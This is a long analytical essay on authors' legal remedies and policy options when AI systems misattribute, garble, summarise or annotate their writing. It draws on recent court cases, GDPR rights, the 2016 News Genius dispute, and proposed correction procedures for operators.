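Software can also garble an author's real words and leave her name on them. Munich's regional court (LG München I) considered this in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a case that GEMA, a German collecting society for music, brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had produced altered versions of the lyrics to nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", in answer to simple questions such as what the words of a song were. GEMA asked the court to ban these outputs and, in a separate order, to stop ChatGPT from attributing the altered lyrics to the original lyricists.

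The court banned the outputs because they infringed copyright but refused to issue the order about names. For two of the songs, ChatGPT had credited the bands rather than the lyricists, so it hadn't made the mistake GEMA complained about. For the others, the judges held that Germany's general right of personality protects people from being credited with someone else's work, but these lyrics were still versions of what the lyricists had written. The false credits also affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where courts intervene only if the consequences are serious, such as stigmatization or social exclusion.

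LG München I rejected GEMA's alternative argument, based on the right to be named as author, because the copyright ban already kept ChatGPT from showing the altered lyrics. The court said an order about naming alone makes sense when an author has to tolerate an altered version or wants it to stay available. Because of the ban, the court also didn't decide whether the outputs distorted the songs under section 14. The judgment is under appeal.

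This reasoning works for songwriters, whose copyright gives them a stronger remedy, but it could leave a gap for columnists. If software wrote a new column and signed it "Ruth Keane", she could invoke the right of personality because the column would be someone else's work. If it garbled her real column, she would have to rely on copyright or section 14, and neither clearly covers a loose paraphrase. Yet readers are more likely to believe a garbled version of something she really wrote than an invented column.

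### What American authors have instead

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but enacted specific moral rights only for certain visual art. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 covers some paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs. It doesn't cover columns, novels or research papers.

Writers once had a partial substitute for moral rights in *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976). The American network ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute Monty Python program, partly to make room for commercials. A federal appeals court held that the cuts probably infringed the group's copyright in its scripts, because ABC's license didn't allow them. It also held that broadcasting the shortened version as Monty Python's work could violate the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, by misrepresenting its origin. An author could make a similar argument about a mangled article under her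 byline.

The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had copied and edited an old television series about the Second World War, whose copyright had expired, and sold the result as its own. The Court held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means the company that produced the physical product, not the person who created its content. An author therefore can't usually rely on the act when an AI answer uses her ideas without credit. Lawyers disagree about how much of *Gilliam* still applies.

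But Dastar took credit for someone else's work. Publishers have had some success suing over the reverse, when software invents an article and credits it to a newspaper.

### Invented articles and famous names

Fourteen publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly because they allege its Command models invent articles and present them as the publishers' work. They say this often happens when a user asks for a particular article and Command can't look things up online. In November 2025, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025) let their trademark claims proceed. The plaintiffs include the Los Angeles Times and Politico, both of which have attached AI text to their own journalists' work.

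A trademark owner must show that someone used its mark in commerce without permission in a way likely to confuse consumers about where a product comes from. Cohere argued that it had used the publishers' names only to identify what the user had asked for. The publishers replied that by this logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel hadn't made. Judge McMahon agreed with the publishers and called theirs "a classic passing-off claim". She also held that *Dastar* restricts claims against companies that present other people's work as their own, not claims against those that falsely credit their own work to others.

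Cohere also objected that nobody had identified a real person who was confused by the articles. The judge didn't require one at this stage. She found confusion plausible because the names were identical and the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies, so readers might assume that Cohere had one too. According to Mondaq's *Cited and indicted trademark trouble in the age of AI hallucinations*, this may be the first decision of its kind. The ruling allows the claim to continue but doesn't establish that Cohere broke the law.

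The ruling is more useful to newspapers than to the people who write for them. A newspaper owns its trademark, while Keane probably doesn't have one in her name. The ruling also concerned whole articles that the publishers never published. Trademark law lets a company name a newspaper to describe the newspaper's work, so one mistake in a summary of a real article would make a much weaker case.

Publishers of well-known titles can also sue for dilution, the weakening of a trademark or damage to its reputation, without proving confusion. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed the Daily News and other newspapers to pursue dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft over text that the software had falsely credited to the papers. Microsoft argued that New York's dilution law unconstitutionally regulated business in other states, but the court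 saw no discrimination against out-of-state companies. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that the same court let PCMag's owner bring a dilution claim that December. Federal dilution law covers only famous marks, so Keane's local paper might not qualify.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the publisher of the New York Post made similar claims against Perplexity, saying it sometimes credits them with false information. The court refused to dismiss the case in August 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) shows that the decision was about whether Perplexity could be sued in New York and didn't test the trademark theory. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that The New York Times has made similar claims. In March 2026, Dow Jones and Perplexity were still arguing over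 evidence, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

Individual writers may do better with the right of publicity, which stops companies from exploiting a person's identity for profit. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright covers the copying of creative work, while this right covers the use of someone's name, likeness, voice or professional reputation.

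Grammarly, a writing assistant, sold a feature called Expert Review that gave paying users AI-generated comments "inspired" by named people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* lists Stephen King, Steven Pinker and less famous academics among them. None appears to have given permission. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026 on behalf of herself and others whose names it had used. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) puts their number in the hundreds. Grammarly has since withdrawn the feature.

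A July 2025 ruling from the same federal court may help Angwin. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had accused the company Lovo of selling AI clones of their voices. Tushnet (2025) reports in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that their trademark claims failed but their claims under New York's publicity law survived. Angwin's case concerns names rather than voices, but New York's law covers both.

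An ordinary summary is much less like Expert Review. American courts generally let people use a person's name to report what that person said or did. "Keane argues that the street should close" does that, even if it leaves out the buses. If her newspaper sold subscribers an "Ask Ruth Keane" chatbot that invented her advice, she would have a far stronger claim, unless her contract allowed it.

### When a summary copies too much

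Copyright protects the way an author expresses herself, but not the facts and ideas she expresses. To win a case over a summary, the copyright owner must show that the AI system's operator copied the work and that the summary is substantially similar to the work's protected parts.

Short factual summaries usually fail that test. The Center for Investigative Reporting, an American nonprofit newsroom, objected in a lawsuit to detailed ChatGPT and Copilot summaries of its articles, mostly in bullet points. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed that claim in April 2025. The summaries repeated facts from the articles but differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Judge Sidney Stein thought the difference was clear enough to decide without a jury. On that reasoning, an operator can safely write "Keane wants Market Street free of cars at weekends once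 more buses are running", because copyright doesn't protect a position on traffic.

Six months later, Stein let novelists proceed with a claim over summaries. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had summarized George R.R. Martin's novels, and that a jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the novels because they used his plots, characters and settings. The decisions are consistent because Martin made up the events in his novels, while a reporter covering a council's vote to keep a street open didn't make up the vote.

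The Cohere case falls between them. The publishers complained about "substitutive summaries", which are detailed enough to replace an article, and gave 75 examples of Command's outputs. They said 50 included verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase. When someone asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes, which is copying by any ordinary standard, even if Cohere calls the output a summary.

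Cohere cited a 1999 appeals court decision about English abstracts of Japanese business news to argue that copying about 20% of an article generally isn't enough for infringement. But as McMahon pointed out, the judges in that case had refused to set a percentage, because what someone copies matters as well as how much. Copying Keane's best paragraph might infringe her copyright even if it were only a tenth of the column. A summary that lists every fact in the column in new words might not infringe, even if it draws away most of the newspaper's readers.

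This also gives operators an incentive to reword. The more closely a summary follows an author's wording and structure, the greater the risk of infringement. Rewording reduces that risk, but it can also drop qualifiers. When Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", it moved further from the original expression and made the quotation false. Short, accurate quotations are usually lawful, so operators can avoid both infringement and distortion, but copyright doesn't make them quote accurately.

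A summary that is too similar to the original may still be lawful in the United States if it is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. None of the rulings on summaries has decided whether they are fair use. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news organizations asked Stein to decide central issues, including fair use, without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. The count is OpenAI's own and leaves out close paraphrases. The publishers stressed the 10.8 million articles that they say the companies took. A decision was still pending in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government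 included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

European operators can't rely on American fair use and need a specific exception, such as the one for quotation. In the GEMA case, LG München I held that this exception didn't cover song lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT. A quotation has to support a point or engage with the work, and the judges thought language models were structurally incapable of doing so. If other courts agree, an AI rebuttal that quotes Keane at length could infringe copyright even if the same rebuttal by a human critic wouldn't. That seems too strict when an operator deliberately builds a tool to comment on articles, because the operator has a purpose for the quotations even if the model has none.

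Whoever owns the copyright decides whether to sue. If Keane's newspaper owns the copyright, it may prefer to license summaries rather than stop them. If she kept it, she would have to pay for the lawsuit herself.

### Correcting personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, so the sentence "Ruth Keane wants to leave the bus service as it is" counts. To have it corrected, she wouldn't have to show that it altered or copied her column or made anyone despise her. The operator normally has a month to respond, and she can complain to a data-protection authority without hiring a lawyer. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

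Article 16 of the GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement of their own, if the purpose of the data requires it. This right comes closer than anything in copyright law to what Keane wants when a summary leaves out the buses. It is uncertain how far the right applies to summaries of an argument, and an operator would say that every summary is incomplete. Keane could answer that a summary meant to tell people her position needs to include the condition it depends on.

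In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. The candidate, Peter Nowak, was a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see an exam paper he had failed. The court also said that he couldn't use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers. By analogy, Keane could ask for the correction of a note that misreports her traffic figure, but not for the removal of a note that correctly says the figure is wrong.

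Political labels raise another issue, because the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which parties people were likely to favor, and one man was offended to learn that it had linked him with a party he disliked. In his case, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a GDPR violation doesn't automatically entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm needn't reach any particular level of seriousness. Unlike him, a columnist has published at least some of her political views, so an operator could rely on an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. But although Keane made her support for buses public, she didn't say publicly that she was "Center Left".

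Errors in a language model's output are difficult to correct. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could only block the information, not correct it. An operator that generates a new summary for every search has no permanent text to edit, but it could check each new summary against the author's correction.

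The right must also be balanced against free expression. EU countries must provide exemptions for journalism and academic work where free expression requires them, so a newspaper that labels its own columns may be exempt from some of the rules. A search engine has a weaker claim to be doing journalism, though courts still weigh the public's interest in finding information. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that Google must remove a link from search results for a person's name if that person shows that a significant part of the linked content is manifestly inaccurate. The case was about links rather than AI text, but an author in Keane's position could prove the mistake just by sending Google her column.

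## How much control should authors have over AI commentary?

An author has a strong claim to have an AI annotation corrected when it misstates her work, but a weak claim to block one because it criticizes her. In 2016, writers and technologists argued about much the same question for annotations written by people.

### The News Genius dispute

Genius began as Rap Genius, a website where fans explained song lyrics. By 2016, its News Genius project had a tool that let anyone comment on almost any web page. To use it, readers could install a browser extension or type "genius.it/" in front of a page's address. The technology writer Glenn Fleishman explains on his blog, Glog, that Genius fetched the page through its own server and laid the comments over a copy, leaving the original unchanged.

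That March, Ella Dawson found critical comments laid over a post on her personal blog. She wrote about living with herpes, and she approved every comment before it appeared on the blog itself. Ingram (2016), in *Genius*, quotes her comparing the experience to "discovering graffiti over some of my most personal work". She asked Genius for a link to report abusive comments and a way for sites to opt out. Genius users then annotated the post where she raised her objections.

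*Genius Web Annotator vs. One Young Woman With a Blog* (Dale, 2016) reports that most of those comments were opinions, and many were dismissive. A few added useful background or praised the blogger. Genius added a "report abuse" button after Katherine Clark, a member of Congress, wrote to the company. Genius refused to offer an opt-out because publishers could use it to cut off conversations they disagreed with. The Parallax's *Whose website is it, anyway?* reports that Genius had one full-time moderator for web comments and more than 100 volunteers, and that people could comment without logging in.

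Gawker, where the editor of News Genius had once worked, sided with Genius in *The Outrage Over People Potentially Being Mean on News Genius Isn't News* (2016). It argued that only people who chose to use Genius saw the comments on Dawson's blog, unlike graffiti in a toilet stall, which everyone who uses the stall sees. It also said that calling rude criticism "abuse" trivialized the experience of people who had received threats. The editor of News Genius had separately told Recode that nobody was exempt from a closer look because of their gender. Fleishman responded to her in Glog's *Web Annotation Addenda* that the main complaint was about context rather than criticism, because Genius used an author's whole page as the setting for its comments.

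Some authors blocked the tool themselves. Vice covered a script for this by the developer Vijith Assar, though installing it took some technical skill. Watters (2017), who writes about education technology, blocked both Genius and Hypothesis, a nonprofit with a similar tool. She had closed her comments section in 2013 after threats of sexual violence. She invited critics to "write your own blog post on your own damn site", but she didn't want to moderate their comments on hers or let a company make money from them.

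Hypothesis conceded more than Genius had. In *Preventing Abuse*, it admitted that its tools for handling abuse were inadequate and that its principle of annotating "without consent" was badly worded. It had written the principle with governments, corporations and other powerful groups in mind. It then interviewed 13 people, including software developers and specialists in online abuse, for *Involving Page Owners in Annotation*. Several thought personal blogs should not be annotated unless the owner opted in. Others would let authors refuse annotation but allow the service to override them in the public interest. Randi Lee Harper, who worked on preventing online abuse, objected that this amounted to telling authors "we think you should have consent but not really".

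Dan Whaley, the founder of Hypothesis, saw problems with respecting every opt-out. In an email discussion with Hunt (2016), a developer of software for commenting on public documents, he asked whether an annotation service should obey one from the government of Turkey, or from a skeptical blogger whose posts people cite in public debates. He also suggested a file called "annotate.txt", in which a site could refuse some kinds of annotation and accept others, such as copy-edits.

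The dispute faded before anyone settled it. Few people adopted web annotation, and an article listed by IndieWeb, a community of people who run their own websites, describes a fire sale of Genius in 2021.

### What automation changes

In 2016, someone had to care enough about a post to write a comment on it. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes AI tools that help people work out what to trust. It estimates that a model could check a tweet and draft a note for roughly one to ten cents. At that price, covering a million posts would cost $10,000 to $100,000, so an obscure blogger could get as much scrutiny as a famous columnist.

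An author also has no critic to argue with when software writes the commentary. When News Genius users criticized an essay about loneliness by the writer Alana Massey, the site's editor, Leah Finnegan, confirmed that she had been the first to annotate it, so Massey could ask her why she had chosen that essay. After the dispute with Dawson, Finnegan said she would be more sensitive about what she annotated. An author who objects to an AI rebuttal can only complain to the operator, and quite possibly nobody there has read the rebuttal.

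The biggest change is that commentary has become more prominent. Gawker's best argument was that readers had to seek out the comments, but Google shows AI Overviews to people who have never asked for one. Peter Seibel, an engineer at Twitter, anticipated this in his interview with Hypothesis. He said that once enough people saw annotations, it wouldn't matter much that they technically left the website unchanged.

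### A false article about diabetes

Suppose a wellness blogger writes that people with type 1 diabetes can replace their insulin with cinnamon. A reader who believed this could die within days. An AI system adds a note that the claim is false and dangerous, with a link to medical guidance.

If authors had a veto, the blogger would use it to remove the note. If personal blogs were off limits unless their owners opted in, he could block the note by doing nothing. Readers most need a note when the author strongly objects to it, so his objection is very weak evidence about whether this one should stay.

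The same goes for more respectable authors. In January 2016, The Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece disputing the record of rising temperatures. Seven climate scientists used Hypothesis to annotate it line by line, pointing out selective evidence and misrepresented research. Dale called their work annotation at its best. The scientists belonged to Climate Feedback, whose fact-checks later led John Stossel to sue. Most of the writers they criticize would probably refuse permission.

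A veto over summaries would also restrict how people read. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to open a page should normally be able to send software to read it for them. They say websites should restrict such software only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means. They are writing about access to websites rather than authors' rights, but the principle applies well to summaries. Whaley (2016) had taken a similar view of human annotators. He thought a page's owner might have a say over comments they publish, but not over notes they make for themselves.

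Keane therefore has no more right to stop readers from asking a chatbot for a summary than to stop them from writing in the margins of their newspapers. The comparison weakens when one company's model answers the same question for a million readers, because a mistake repeated across those private answers can reach as many people as a published one.

### A column without its buses

If an AI Overview leaves out Keane's condition about buses, most of the harm falls on her and very little on the operator. She may also be the only person who notices. If a rival columnist misread her, she could write to that newspaper and reach many of the same readers, but she can't reach the people who saw the Overview because she doesn't know who they are.

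In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that writers work partly for social rewards, such as a reputation for expertise, which depend on people knowing who wrote what. An Overview that leaves out the buses credits Keane with a plan she doesn't support. The researchers want creators, users and the companies that connect them to negotiate how AI systems should attribute work in each field, but acknowledge that the companies have far more power. A columnist negotiating alone with Google would win no concessions, so she needs some rights that don't depend on her ability to bargain.

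Keane's complaint deserves more weight than the blogger's because she knows her own column very well, while he is a poor judge of whether cinnamon can replace insulin. Authors should therefore have considerable control over how AI systems describe their work, but only a right to reply to criticism of it. When an author disputes a description, the operator should still check it against the text. For example, if the blogger claims that he only recommended cinnamon alongside insulin, the operator can read his post to see whether he did.

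This division doesn't fully answer Dawson, whose critics mostly hadn't misquoted her. Larisa Mann, a researcher interviewed by Hypothesis, wanted to give individuals a choice, but not governments, newspapers or corporations. She admitted it isn't easy to write a policy, or an algorithm, "to determine who has power". Keane, for example, writes for a newspaper but has little power herself, and the wellness blogger is an individual who may have a million followers.

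Sorting annotations by what they respond to would be easier. An operator could decline to generate rebuttals to someone's account of her own illness, since few readers need an opposing view of it, and still correct a medical claim in the same post. Some cases would remain difficult, such as Dawson's post, which also made a public argument about how people talk about herpes. But people can still write their own rebuttals when an operator leaves one out.

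### Measures short of a veto

Operators could give authors some control in at least seven ways.

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Operator sends the author the annotation | Finding current addresses | Meta, for community notes |
| Preview | Author sees the text before readers do | Delay | Academia.edu, for podcasts |
| Author correction | Author edits the text or submits a fix | Self-serving edits | Proposed for the ACM's library |
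| Attached reply | Author's answer appears beside the annotation | Space and moderation | Newspapers, for human criticism |
| Exact passages | Each statement comes with the words that support it | Clutter and extra checking | Google, through some of its links |
| Machine-made label | A notice tells readers that software wrote the text | Almost nothing | Google, X and the ACM |
| Removal during a complaint | Operator hides the text until it decides | Authors can bury true criticism | Web hosts, for copyright complaints |

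Notice matters most because an author can't use the other remedies for an annotation she doesn't know about. Involving authors was also the main recommendation from Hypothesis's interviews, though these gathered the opinions of 13 people and didn't test whether notice reduces errors. Notice works well when a publisher posts one lasting summary of each article, but badly for AI Overviews, whose wording changes almost every time they are generated. Telling the wellness blogger about the note does no harm, as long as the note isn't held back until he answers.

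A preview can keep an error like the one in Williams-Hoffman's Q&A from reaching readers. But it delays urgent corrections, so it suits summaries better than warnings.

*Virtual Comments*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, goes further by proposing that LessWrong, a forum for long posts about AI and reasoning, have a language model imitate its users' comments on an unpublished draft. The author could use the comments to fix problems in the draft, and they would disappear on publication. If the forum kept any, it should mark them as AI-written, collapse them and put them below the human ones. This is very good for the author, but readers of the cinnamon post would never learn that the model had generated objections.

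Gwern also noticed a danger in asking a model for comments that would score highly with other users. Those users value evidence, so the model might invent some, such as "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" An author can ignore such a comment on a draft, but readers who see it under a published post could take it for someone's real experience.

Letting authors correct AI commentary gives the work to the person who can do it fastest. Nelson, who suggested wiki-style editing for the ACM's summaries, would also like several versions of each, written for audiences such as high school students. Authors might resent these versions less because they don't compete with the abstract, but there would be more text to check. Editing rights would be a bad idea for the cinnamon post, because the blogger could quickly change "dangerous" to "controversial".

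An attached reply is most useful against labels and rebuttals. Keane can't prove that the label "Center Left" is false, for example, but can explain why it misleads. German press laws already give people the right to have newspapers print their reply to a factual claim about them. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates (*Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, 1974), so replies to AI commentary there would probably depend on operators choosing to offer them. If a summary is false, correcting it is better than leaving it up with a reply beneath it.

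Links to exact passages help only readers who follow them, and few do. Forethought suggests a button labeled "does the paper actually say that?" that would show the claim beside the source's words. This should expose an invented quotation immediately. It would help less with omissions, because the passage shown beside "Keane wants Market Street closed to cars at weekends" might also leave out Keane's point about buses.

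The best evidence is on labels, which did little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Labels are still worth having because they cost almost nothing and show authors whom to complain to.

Removing the annotation while a complaint is pending gives the author the most power. If the wellness blogger could hide the warning by complaining, he would keep complaining. But hiding a disputed description of Keane's column does readers little harm, since they can still read the column. Hiding the disputed text could also have helped the Munich publishers while they waited weeks for Google to deal with their complaint.

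### Plans to annotate the whole web

Forethought's designs go well beyond what Genius attempted. One would put short notes beside questionable claims anywhere on the internet when software predicts that a broad range of readers will find the notes helpful. Another would underline manipulative language and misused citations. A third would rate public figures on whether their past statements and predictions turned out to be true, and attach "health warnings" to the unreliable ones. Forethought hopes that people will lie less if they expect readers to notice.

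Forethought's designs offer authors one real benefit, a writing tool that warns them about sentences readers are likely to misunderstand. Keane could use it to see that her condition about buses is easy to miss. She would have much less say after publication. Readers could rate the notes, but the designs include no way to notify her or display her reply. Forethought's main question about the people it would rate is "How do you avoid being sued?" Its main answer is to publish the method and make clear that the ratings only report the results.

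Publishing the method would help, but the ratings also need to be accurate enough to reward honesty. Suppose a tracker catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It checks 1,000 statements by Keane, of which 20 are false, and flags

0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67.

Nearly three-quarters of those flags are mistakes. A careless rival has 100 false statements out of 1,000, and the tracker flags

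0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × 900 = 90 + 45 = 135.

The rival makes five times as many errors as Keane but looks only twice as bad. These rates are invented, but in general, the more careful an author is, the larger the share of flags on her work that will be wrong. Letting authors contest flags would therefore serve Forethought's own goal, because authors have the strongest motive to find the wrong ones.

The cost of the software also makes shared errors more likely. Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on a page, and a system that queries a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) each time:

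30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens an hour.

By one estimate, analyzing an article with AI costs between $1 and hundreds of dollars, which is too much for most individual readers. The obvious way to save money is to analyze each article once and show everyone the result. Every reader would then see any mistake in the analysis, but a single correction could also reach them all.

Small versions of these tools already exist, such as ZeroPath's *OpenErrata*, a browser extension that underlines false claims in red on LessWrong, Substack, Wikipedia and X. It is meant to leave jokes and disputed claims alone. Anyone can inspect the prompt, reasoning and sources behind a correction, which is more openness than Google offers. But ZeroPath's description doesn't mention notifying authors or letting them reply, and a post that passes the check looks the same as an unchecked one. The extension's listing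 showed 19 users in March 2026, so Gawker's defense of Genius also applies to it for now.

Skeptik, a prototype described by Arizona State University, marks suspected fallacies in news articles. A red line might mark a straw man, an argument against something the other side never claimed. Readers can click for an explanation, then for evidence and counterarguments. But checking whether Keane has set up a straw man requires information about what her opponents said, which may not appear in her column. A wrong flag would be a false accusation that she misrepresented other people.

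### A possible correction procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that no operator is known to use. The time limits are guesses at what would be fast enough for authors and practical for operators.

1. The operator sends the author each lasting annotation, with a link for complaints. A publisher annotating its own authors' work gives them three days to check a summary before readers see it. Warnings about health or safety go up at once.
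2. An author who objects quotes the disputed sentence, along with the passage that contradicts it, or states that nothing in the work supports it.
3. Within one day, the operator compares the sentence with the work. If the sentence misdescribes the work, the operator hides it. If the complaint is about criticism, the annotation stays up, marked as disputed, with a reply from the author of up to 100 words.
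4. Within seven days, a person reviews the complaint and gives reasons for the decision. If the operator misses this deadline, it hides any disputed description of the work but leaves criticism in place.
5. The operator keeps the correction and checks every new annotation of that work against it.
6. A public error log records the wrong sentence, the passage that disproves it, when the error appeared and disappeared, and roughly how many people saw it. The author can ask the operator to leave out the wording if printing it would spread an accusation.

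Keane would quote her sentence about buses, and the misleading line would be gone within a day. The fifth step matters most for AI Overviews, which might otherwise leave out the buses again the next morning. The wellness blogger could complain too, but the warning would stay because he couldn't point to a passage showing that the note had misdescribed his post. His reply would have to address the note and couldn't repeat his advice about insulin.

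The procedure would take a fair amount of work. If an operator publishes a million annotations a month, authors dispute 1% of them, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 15 / 60 = 2,500 hours,

or about 16 full-time employees. Google could easily afford that, but a small journal publisher with the same rate of complaints might do better to produce fewer summaries.

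Operators also have reason to resist the error log because, in an American defamation case, an entry would be good evidence that the company knew a statement was false. That evidence could hurt the company badly if its software repeated the mistake. A legislature could encourage honest logs by protecting operators that correct errors on time and prevent them from recurring. Without such protection, a company's lawyers may well advise it to fix mistakes quietly, as Elsevier did.
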